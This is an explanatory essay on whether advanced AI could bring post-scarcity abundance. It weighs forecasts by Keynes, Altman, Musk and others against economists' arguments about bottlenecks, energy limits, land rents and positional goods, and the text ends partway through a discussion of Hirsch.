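# Will advanced AI bring post-scarcity abundance?

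## What post-scarcity means and who predicts it

Post-scarcity is a state in which most or all goods are so plentiful that nobody needs to ration them by price. The idea predates computers, but in recent years the people who build AI have become its best-known advocates. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects AI and robots to make nearly everything cheap. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects money to stop mattering. Many economists accept only part of this, arguing that cheap production would still leave land, energy, exclusive goods and status scarce.

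### Scarcity, shortage and three kinds of abundance

Economists call a thing scarce if people would want more of it than there is when its price is zero. Bread in a well-stocked supermarket is scarce, because the shelf would soon be bare if the shop stopped charging. Air at ground level is not, because everybody can breathe as much as they like and leave enough for others. In everyday speech, a thing is scarce when the shop has run out of it. Economists call that a shortage, meaning that buyers want more than sellers have to offer at the current price. Scarcity lasts longer than a shortage, which usually ends when the price rises or more stock arrives.

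Rich countries have therefore got rid of most shortages and very little scarcity. Their shops are full partly because prices turn some buyers away.

Forecasts of AI abundance differ in how much they expect to change. The weakest claim is the cheap-goods claim, that AI will make most reproducible goods and services very cheap. The plenty-for-all claim is that everyone will be able to live well without needing a wage. The strongest is the end-of-money claim, that so little will be scarce that prices, money and markets lose their use. People often argue for the first claim and then assume the other two, but neither follows from it. A person with no income can't buy even cheap goods, and a society that gave everyone a comfortable income could still use money to allocate scarce things, such as homes with a sea view.

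A song file, a loaf of bread and a beachfront plot show where the claims part company.

Digital song files are about as close to post-scarcity as any good has come. Another copy costs almost nothing to make, and one listener's copy doesn't leave less for anyone else. Even if the files were free, there would be enough for the whole world. Listeners still pay largely because copyright lets owners withhold the files and because musicians, whose time is scarce, need an income. So the law can keep a price on a good that technology has made abundant.

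A loaf of bread takes wheat, land, fuel, an oven, a lorry and several people's work. If AI replaced the work and reduced the other inputs, a loaf might cost a penny, and the claim that goods will become cheap would be true of bread. Bakers could plausibly make all the bread anyone wants, since people can eat only so much. But someone who had lost their job to AI could buy the loaf only if somebody gave them the money, and living well also takes a home, heating and medicine. Without money, someone or something would still have to divide land and fuel between bread and everything else, a division now made through prices.

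Robots could build a house on the beachfront plot for very little money, but they could not make more of that particular bay, and if the plot were free, thousands of people would want it. This is a serious problem for the end-of-money claim, which holds only if people either stop wanting such places or accept another way of allocating them, such as a lottery or a waiting list. It does not refute the cheap-goods claim, which covers only what producers can reproduce, or the plenty-for-all claim, since a person can live well somewhere else.

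### Two forecasts that have had time to come true

The British economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicted during the Depression that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He reasoned that if capital grew by 2 per cent a year, it would multiply seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 per cent a year. Humanity would then have solved, or nearly solved, what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. He thought people would still want some work to keep them contented, and that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough.

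Keynes saw the obvious objection, that human wants have no limit, and met it by dividing needs in two. Absolute needs are those people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as hunger. Relative needs are those whose satisfaction lifts a person above others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. His forecast rests on the absolute ones, which he thought people could satisfy fairly soon and then turn their energies elsewhere. (The economist Fred Hirsch later built a theory of "positional goods" on much the same ground.)

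Keynes was right about output per person, which in Britain and the United States is already within the range he predicted, with a few years left before his deadline. It reached that range even though he had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, and both occurred. But he was badly wrong about leisure. Full-time workers in both countries work close to forty hours a week, down from the high forties around 1930.

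Friedman (2015) argues in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that people did not take their gains as free time in large part because of how income was distributed. Average income rose as Keynes expected, but a typical family's income rose more slowly, so most households never reached the point at which Keynes thought they would work less. Friedman also cites habit and the wish to keep up with others. Both explanations matter for AI because they describe an economy that passed Keynes's test of plenty but whose members still felt they had to work.

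The second forecast, about jobs, came in March 1964, when a committee of activists, academics and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on what they called cybernation, the joining of computers to self-regulating machines. The committee, which included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, argued in *The Triple Revolution* (Agger, Armstrong and colleagues, 1964) that such systems had almost unlimited productive capacity and needed less and less human labour. Because most people could buy goods only if they had a job, fewer jobs would mean fewer buyers, and machines would sit idle while people went without. The committee proposed giving every family an adequate income as a right.

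"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, noted that official unemployment had not dropped below 5.5 per cent so far that decade. It estimated that over eight million people wanted work but had none, twice the official count. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, and predicted that private job creation would probably all but stop.

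Unemployment fell below 4 per cent within two years of the memorandum, and the United States now has more than twice the 69 million jobs it counted. The memorandum mistook a slack labour market for a permanent change. Its other claim, that the country could already produce enough for everyone but had no mechanism for getting it to them, has held up better. It counted 38 million Americans in poverty. Output has since multiplied several times over, yet the official count is still around 36 million. That is real progress, because the population has nearly doubled and the official measure leaves out many benefits, but it is much less than the growth in output alone would suggest.

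### Altman's argument

Altman (2021) gave his fullest account of AI abundance in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years.

Altman says people can afford a better life if they get more money or if prices fall. He prefers falling prices because they make everyone wealthier. He argues that labour keeps prices up, calling it "the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain". The buyer of a house pays the builders and, through the price of bricks and timber, the people who dug the clay, felled the trees and drove the lorries. AI that can do all of this work cuts the cost at each stage, and the savings add up.

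His example is a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on the site. The house then costs little more than renting the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent falls too. The argument relies mostly on this last step, because it traces most of the cost of any machine to work done by cheaper machines.

Even if robots build other robots, the price of what they make still includes ore, energy, land and whatever profit the owners can charge. Altman leaves out the cost of land by assuming that the buyer already has a site. Elsewhere in the essay he calls land one of the "few truly finite assets" and expects its value to rise faster as people grasp what AI will do.

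He then asks readers to imagine the price of everything, including housing and education, halving every two years for decades. After twenty years, or ten halvings, a $400,000 house would cost about $390. Altman presents this as a vision and gives no starting date. Prices outside computing have not begun to fall at anything like this rate. US consumer prices have risen by more than a fifth since he wrote. That rise reflects general inflation, but food and housing have not halved relative to wages either.

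The forecasts he put dates on were more modest. He wrote that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, which they now do. They would do assembly-line work within a decade, and almost everything else in the decades after that.

Altman warned that without new policy, most people would end up worse off than in 2021 even if goods became cheap, because power would shift from workers to owners. He proposed taxing companies and land to pay every adult a dividend. He describes a future with plenty for all that still uses money, in which "everything necessary will be cheap, and everyone will have enough money".

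Four years later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two and good governance, he wrote, "we can theoretically have anything else". He describes a scenario in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, and those robots can then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories. They could build more robots, as well as the chip plants and data centres that make more intelligence. As data centres automate, he expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity. He also expects people to find new things to want, which counts against any hope that demand will one day run out.

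Altman's best evidence is the falling price of AI. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes another of Altman's essays from that year, which says that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. That is much faster than Moore's law, but AI is a digital service, much closer to a song file than to a loaf of bread.

Events have borne out some of the 2025 essay, in which Altman thought that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (iFeng), recounts that late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption. Robots are less far along. In a 2026 interview summarised by 龙玥 (Long Yue) in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said their "ChatGPT moment", the point of mass adoption, was two to three years away.

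His newer statements are more confident about the outcome and more cautious about how we get there. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control (Sanders, 2026). He also expects AI to push prices down so far that GDP may fall while people live much better (新浪财经 [Sina Finance], 2026). GDP can fall this way because it adds up what buyers pay. If the price of a service drops from $100 to $1, its contribution to GDP shrinks unless people buy at least a hundred times as much of it.

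In the same conversation, excerpted in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman criticised how his own industry had sold abundance. He said it had in effect offered people material wealth in exchange for their freedom and their say over the future, which sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet.

He has also become more cautious about how quickly change will come. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted in August 2026 that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected rapid upheaval in the software industry, and had underestimated the inertia of companies and people, including himself. A month earlier, according to 茄子's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), he had named chips and electricity as the main physical obstacles to abundant intelligence.

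Altman now contradicts Keynes on leisure. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI …*, quotes him as saying that the four-hour week never arrives and that he does not expect AI to change this. He thinks people will be busier after superintelligence than they expected, and secretly happy about it. His company leaves the question more open. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for more than incremental policy on the way to superintelligence. The Decoder lists among its proposals trials of a four-day week at full pay and a public fund that would pass some of the proceeds of AI growth to citizens.

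### Other proponents

Altman's prediction falls between more cautious and more extreme ones. Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional within ten to twenty years and that money would eventually stop being relevant. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He was more confident about medicine than about whether poor countries would get their share of the benefits. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke in 2025 interviews of "radical abundance" after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. He called the fair distribution of that abundance a political question.

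The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), measures abundance by falling prices, trusts markets to deliver it and rejects a basic income. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, predicted at the TED conference in 2018 that people in rich countries would be able to live very well on a basic income by the early 2030s. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler promised plenty within a generation in their book *Abundance* (2012).

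The British writer Aaron Bastani sees the same falling costs as an argument for socialism. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he expects solar power, automation, asteroid mining, gene editing and cultured meat to make energy, labour, materials, health and food almost free, as digital copying did for music. He argues that firms cannot profit from things that cost nothing to reproduce, so they will use patents and copyright to keep them scarce. He proposes common ownership, with free housing, transport, health care and education for everyone. Bastani and Andreessen largely agree about the technology, but they disagree about who would obstruct abundance. Bastani thinks it would be the companies that investors like Andreessen back.

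| Who | Claim | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Plenty for all | 2030s | Good governance; policy that spreads the gains |
| Musk | End of money | Work optional by about 2035–2045; no date for money | AI and humanoid robots keep improving |
| Amodei | Cheap goods, above all medicine; plenty for all as a hope | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Society avoids the worst risks and works to share the benefits |
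| Hassabis | Plenty for all | From about 2030 | Safe AGI; fair distribution |
| Andreessen | Cheap goods | No date | Free markets; no brake on technology |
| Kurzweil | Plenty for all | 2030s | Exponential progress continues; states pay a basic income |
| Diamandis | Plenty for all | Within a generation of 2012 | Innovators and philanthropists take up the task |
| Bastani | Plenty for all, with markets in retreat | Coming decades | Common ownership; free basic services |

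Only Musk predicts the end of money without much qualification. Most of the others predict only plenty for everyone, and nearly all of those add a political condition that advances in AI alone would not meet.

Members of r/singularity, a Reddit forum with millions of members, are divided in the same way. Hopeful posters look forward to an income for everyone, cures for ageing, and time for family, games or virtual worlds. Doubters ask why the owners of the machines would share anything once they no longer need workers, and point to rents that keep rising while AI gets cheaper. The doubters became so numerous that some enthusiasts founded a rival forum, r/accelerate, and complained in its description that r/singularity had filled up with opponents of AI.

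Some critics object to all such predictions. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they say have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promise of utopia helps companies gather power and escape blame for the harm their systems do now, and that engineers should instead build narrower systems that they can properly test. The charge about power and blame may well be fair to particular companies, but neither it nor the charge about eugenics bears on whether machines will make goods cheap. People with quite different commitments have made the same forecast. The signatories of 1964 included Bayard Rustin, an organiser of the March on Washington, and Bastani wants to take the machines away from the companies.

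## How cheap AI could make production, and the limits set by bottlenecks and energy

A firm pays for labour, equipment, energy and materials. AI replaces labour directly, but Altman points out that the prices of the other three also include wages, so AI can make them cheaper too. How much AI could cut the price of a good therefore depends on how much of that price goes to workers anywhere along the supply chain.

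Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that capital's share of the price of US computers and electronic products has stayed at around 50 per cent, counting capital's share at their suppliers too. That money goes to the owners of things such as machines, buildings, mines and patents. The other half pays workers. Even for a chip plant that looks almost empty, these include the people who designed its machines, mined its copper and drove its deliveries. In this sense, Trammell says, nobody has fully automated the production of anything yet.

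If AI did all the human work that goes into a laptop for free, and owners of capital kept earning what they earn now, the laptop would cost half as much. The price could fall much further only if the half that goes to owners also shrank. Some of it would, because owners spend part of their income replacing worn-out machines, which robots could build more cheaply. But owners would still want a profit and could still charge for ore.

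### Bottleneck arithmetic

If the steps that make up 80 per cent of a good's cost become free and the others stay the same, the good still costs a fifth as much as before. More generally, if a share *s* of the cost disappears, the cost falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is ten for 90 per cent and a hundred for 99 per cent. For a $400,000 house to cost $390 after twenty years, as Altman envisions, 99.9 per cent of its cost would have to disappear.

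A step that stays slow or costly in this way is a bottleneck, and improving it soon matters more than further progress elsewhere. If the 80 per cent becomes ten times cheaper, the good costs 28 per cent of its old price. Making those steps free would save only another 8 percentage points, while halving the cost of the other 20 per cent would save 10.

Steps that are hard to automate can also become more expensive. When some industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy, and employers whose work has not changed must pay more to keep their staff. Economists call this cost disease. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned about $17 an hour when the average wage in India was $2 to $3. They earned more because the economy around them was richer, not because they poured coffee many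 times faster than an Indian worker could. Cost disease helps explain why televisions have become cheap while childcare has not.

Amodei, who is much more hopeful about AI than most economists, listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed, so experiments take time. Some questions lack data. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits hold people back, and physics rules some things out altogether. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, though not around physics. Laws could still slow housing, for instance, because a builder would have to wait for planning permission even if AI drew up the plans in minutes.

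### Machines that build machines

Much of this arithmetic would change if machines could do every step, including making more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast such an economy could grow. He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds.

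Binder replaced the workers in these tables with robots and computer chips. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. At that rate, the whole set of factories, mines and power plants would take about a year to build a second set.

Today's economy cannot do this because it lacks the people to run the second set. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. Binder finds that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it gave half its output to consumers.

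His main assumption is that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, though he says current systems are not close to this. He also assumes that robots will be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth. His other assumptions are cautious, since he keeps 2017 production methods and allows for no new technology.

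The treatment of chips is probably the weakest part of this analysis. Chips make up a small share of total cost, but manufacturers may not be able to make more of them quickly. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a shortage of even a cheap part can delay production of an expensive robot.

Binder has a good reply to the general worry about bottlenecks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is the same arithmetic as before, but a twentyfold increase would be enough for most of what people mean by abundance.

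Binder does not expect abundance to come at once. At first, he expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and the prices of physical goods to rise. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, which he thinks is possible within a decade or so of full automation.

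Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar rate using a rougher method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). US manufacturers produce about half as much value in a year as their physical capital is worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar lowered this estimate to about one year because robots can work at night and AI could manage factories better.

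Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to come in three stages. In the first, before capable robots exist, AI would direct human workers through phones and sensors. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. Autonomous robot factories would follow in the second stage. In the third, very small machines would copy themselves in days or weeks, a pace based on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce.

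The tenfold figure is hard to believe. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, partly because they have better equipment and products. An AI giving instructions over a phone could not supply those. If the figure were right, the world could come close to Binder's standard of plenty without any new robots. The final stage depends on technology that nobody has built, and Davidson and Hadshar present the whole analysis as a rough note.

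### Materials and energy

Materials would probably slow growth but not stop it. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's tables, so even much more expensive ore would add little to most prices. Copper is harder to supply than iron because miners have already used up many of the richest deposits, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

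Energy sets a firmer limit. The International Energy Agency puts the world's energy supply at about 650 exajoules a year, or roughly 20 terawatts. According to NASA, Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or about 122,000 terawatts in total. If output doubled every year for ten years, it would grow 1,024-fold. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach about 20,500 terawatts, a sixth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

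Nobody could run such an economy on Earth. Today's solar panels would have to cover an area about the size of the planet's surface, oceans included, to power it. Nuclear or fusion plants would need less room, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. That heat would add about 40 watts per square metre, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Material plenty needs far less energy. If everyone alive used energy at the current American rate of about nine kilowatts, the world would need around 75 terawatts, less than four times what it uses now. Binder's tenfold increase in output would take 200 terawatts if energy use rose in proportion. Solar panels covering about 3 per cent of the world's land could supply that. Building them would be an enormous project, but 200 terawatts is less than a five-hundredth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.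 Energy limits would therefore still allow everyone a comfortable life, even though they rule out endless growth on Earth.

Greater efficiency would only slightly delay reaching the limit at these growth rates, since a tenfold improvement would allow a little over three more doublings. Moving industry into space would help far more, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and factories in orbit could release their heat into space. But energy use that doubled every year would exceed the Sun's total output after about 44 years.

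### Why many economists expect much less

The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate in 2024. According to MIT Sloan, he started from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist nearly 20 per cent of US labour-market tasks. He judged that only a quarter of those, or 5 per cent of all tasks, would be worth handing to AI. Using savings other researchers had measured in real workplaces, he estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. That would make the average good less than 1 per cent cheaper to produce.

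The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They used the same formula with different assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

Acemoglu's inputs reflected the AI of about 2023, and systems can now do far more. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he still expected a gain of only about 0.55 per cent over a decade. He said that huge gains would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. In October he called AI "potentially very important and transformative", in a debate reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He therefore disagrees with forecasts like Binder's largely about whether AI will soon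 be able to do nearly all human work.

The economic historian Robert Gordon based his doubts on the history of American growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, running water and the combustion engine changed daily life in ways that computers have not matched, and he forecast that output per person would grow by only 0.8 per cent a year to 2040. He later bet the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity growth would average no more than 1.8 per cent a year in the 2020s. Gordon's history is a good reason to distrust excitement about any one invention, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could replace labour in general, because no earlier invention did that.

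Charles Jones of Stanford takes that possibility seriously but still expects a slow start. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of interdependent tasks in which the weakest link limits total output. In a version with two tasks, output *Y* is given by 1/*Y* = 1/*A* + 1/*B*, where *A* and *B* are the amounts of each task. If both are 10, output is 5. Raising *A* alone to 1,000 increases output only to 9.9, and no increase in *A* can raise it above 10.

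Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023. They project that if automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

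Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the large gains will come only once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. Peter McCluskey, of the blog Bayesian Investor, argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that this will happen sooner than Jones allows. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Binder agree that full automation could make growth explode. They differ mainly because Binder starts his calculation at full automation, while Jones models the decades it might take to get there.

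GDP growth is an imperfect test of whether AI would make goods cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that physical output could grow explosively even if something held GDP back. For instance, consumers might spend most of their income on services provided by people while factories produced almost unlimited goods.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline, though Amodei has said that AI could bring 10 to 15 per cent. They argue that double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on whatever gets automated, buyers for the output, no ruinous cyberattacks, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Their baseline is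 still high by historical standards. At 4.7 per cent a year, an economy doubles in 15 years.

### Scenarios to 2030 and the evidence so far

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its three scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much time it saves. The paper gives no probabilities for the results.

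| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Productivity compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is only about 50 per cent above its 2024 level, which is a long way from abundance. The model covers only cognitive work and leaves out advances in robotics, so it doesn't cover what would happen if machines also built houses and grew food. The extreme scenario does produce cost disease, because wages outside office and professional jobs end up 34 per cent higher than they would have been without AI, which would make a plumber or a builder more expensive to hire.

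Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. But answers varied widely, with about 30 per cent of respondents expecting AI to save no time on tasks that suit it and 49 per cent expecting it to at least halve the time.

People who build AI expect much more. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. Staff may know more about what is coming, but they also do much of their work on computers, where AI is strongest. Moll and Imas suspect that insiders generalise from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

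AI has improved quickly at computer work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had reached 41.3 per cent.

People use AI for much less work than it could help with. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with tasks making up 14 per cent of all work, but that people used it for only about a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 per cent of the total. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far.

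Robots are at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, but this was a proof of concept. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought, which thinks it could double in one year after full automation.

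For now, AI is making some goods more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other equipment enough to raise US inflation. Phones use the same kinds of memory, and Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more that year. Patel notes that Nvidia's H100 AI chip also costs more to rent than it did three years ago, despite much better newer chips, because smarter models have made each hour of computing more valuable.

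Memory prices should ease as manufacturers open new plants. But if Binder is right about the early years of automation, a rush to build robots would push up the prices of machine tools, factories and construction labor in the same way.

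## Land, positional goods and status

Suppose a new house costs $400,000, of which $160,000 pays for the land and $240,000 for the building. If robots cut the cost of the building by 90 per cent, to $24,000, the house costs $184,000, or 54 per cent less. Land then makes up 87 per cent of the price.

If robots cut the cost of building a house from $240,000 to $24,000, the buyer may not get to keep the saving. Suppose two families want the same plot and can each afford $400,000 for the land and construction together. Before the robots, neither could offer more than $160,000 for the land. Now each can offer up to $376,000. If no other plot suits them as well, their bidding could raise the total price to what it was before, and the seller of the land would collect the $216,000 saved on construction.

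Land prices already drive house prices more than construction costs do. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied 14 rich countries in *No Price Like Home* (2017) and attributed about 80 per cent of the rise in house prices since the Second World War to rising land prices.

### Could landowners take the gains?

Economists call land a fixed factor because nobody can produce more of it in a given place. Rent is what the owner earns from land beyond what it takes to keep it in use. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have modelled what happens to rents and wages when a machine can do exactly what a worker does. In their model, adding machines lowers wages at first, because labour becomes plentiful compared with buildings and equipment. If firms can also add buildings and equipment, wages recover and workers end up no worse off. But if production also needs land, land eventually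 limits growth, real wages fall, and the gains go to landowners.

For example, suppose output depends only on land and labour, and landowners always receive a fifth of it. With land fixed, output then grows in proportion to *L*^0.8, where *L* is the number of workers, human or machine. If robots multiply the workforce by 32, output and landowners' income both rise 16-fold, but pay per worker halves, so a person who owned no land would be poorer.

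Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers could lose even if factories needed no land, because people need somewhere to live. Rich owners of machines could outbid workers for homes near city centres and leave them with longer commutes.

History gives some reason to doubt that advanced AI will eventually make land rents a much larger share of income. Farmland rents fell from roughly a fifth of English national income in the eighteenth century to well under 1 per cent today, because farmers learned to grow much more on each acre and people spent a smaller part of their income on food. Builders also have several ways to economise on city land, though this is harder.

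Robots can build more densely. If ten flats replace one house on a $160,000 plot, the land costs $48,000 per flat even if its owner triples the price. Tall buildings cost more per floor than low ones, so cheap construction would help most where land is most expensive. Doubling the speed of travel would also put four times as much land within an hour of the centre. Robots could also build new towns. American cropland costs roughly $6,000 an acre, or about $750 a house at eight houses to the acre, excluding roads and pipes.

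New towns have often struggled because people want to live near jobs and friends. If AI took over most jobs, fewer people would need to live near an employer, and part of the extra amount people pay for housing in big cities might disappear. There would then probably be enough land for everyone to have a good home, as long as planning laws let people build and everyone could afford to pay. Homes in the most popular places would still go to the highest bidder.

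### When cheap goods raise rents

Cheaper goods leave people with more money to spend on land only if they don't use the savings to buy more goods. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, turns this into a formula. In Song's model, people buy automated goods and a good in fixed supply, such as land. They also use a general resource, either directly or as the raw material for automated goods. The result is:

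total rent = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*)

*M* is the total amount of the general resource. People buy *X* automated goods at a price of *q* each, so they spend *qX* on them in total. β measures how strongly people want the fixed good, and γ how strongly they want to use the resource directly. The formula holds because people in the model always split their remaining spending between the fixed good and direct use of the resource in the ratio β to γ.

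Let β equal γ and *M* equal 100. If people spend 60 on automated goods, total rent is 40. If automation cuts that spending to 10, rent rises to 90. (Total spending can exceed 100 because owners also spend the rent they receive.) But if the price of automated goods falls by 90% and people buy ten times as many, they still spend 60 and rent stays at 40. If they buy even more, rent falls.

The effect on rents therefore depends on how quickly people tire of extra goods. They tired of extra food fairly quickly, and the same seems to have been true of computing, at least until recently. Work by Charles Jones, cited on Patel's podcast, shows that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. If most automated goods follow this pattern, rents will rise.

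Higher rents would hurt tenants much more than owners. In the example with β equal to γ, a tenant with 1 per cent of the economy's purchasing power and no land can use 0.5 per cent of the land. Someone with the same purchasing power who also owns 1 per cent of the land can use 1 per cent.

Song applies the same reasoning to computer chips. Owners of a fixed stock of chips lose their rent if technology keeps raising each chip's output and demand stops growing, but keep it if the chips set a hard limit on how much anyone can produce. The model leaves out the construction of new flats and towns, so it probably overstates how far rents would rise over several decades.

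### Hirsch's argument against growth

Land is one of the positional goods that Fred Hirsch described in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that as people grow richer and meet their basic needs, they seek things such as seaside homes, top jobs and places at elite universities. Nobody can supply many more of these without spoiling them. So even with growth, not everyone who wants them can have them, and people waste effort competing for them.

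In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) distinguishes several reasons why Hirsch thought the supply of positional goods was limited. Some goods are naturally scarce, such as wild landscapes and paintings by Old Masters. AI could make a perfect copy of a Rembrandt, which would satisfy people who want to look at it but not those who want the original. Other goods, such as quiet suburbs and undiscovered beaches, get worse as more people arrive, though better transport and new towns could spread people out. Rank is also scarce, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth however much the economy produces.

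Many economists now follow Robert Frank in calling a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others. Tyssedal points out that Hirsch's idea is broader. For example, people want access to the sea because they like the sea, so they would still compete for the coast in a society free of envy.

Hirsch's claim about waste is easiest to see in education. When more people earn degrees, employers can ask for higher ones, and applicants study longer for the same number of top jobs. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) compares this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view and soon everyone else has to as well. Hirsch's son Donald later gave the example of two-earner couples in London, who compete for well-placed houses, road space and nannies. But he also argues in *Note Biografiche* that education is not purely competitive, because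 a better-educated workforce produces more. That argument would be weaker if AI did most of the producing.

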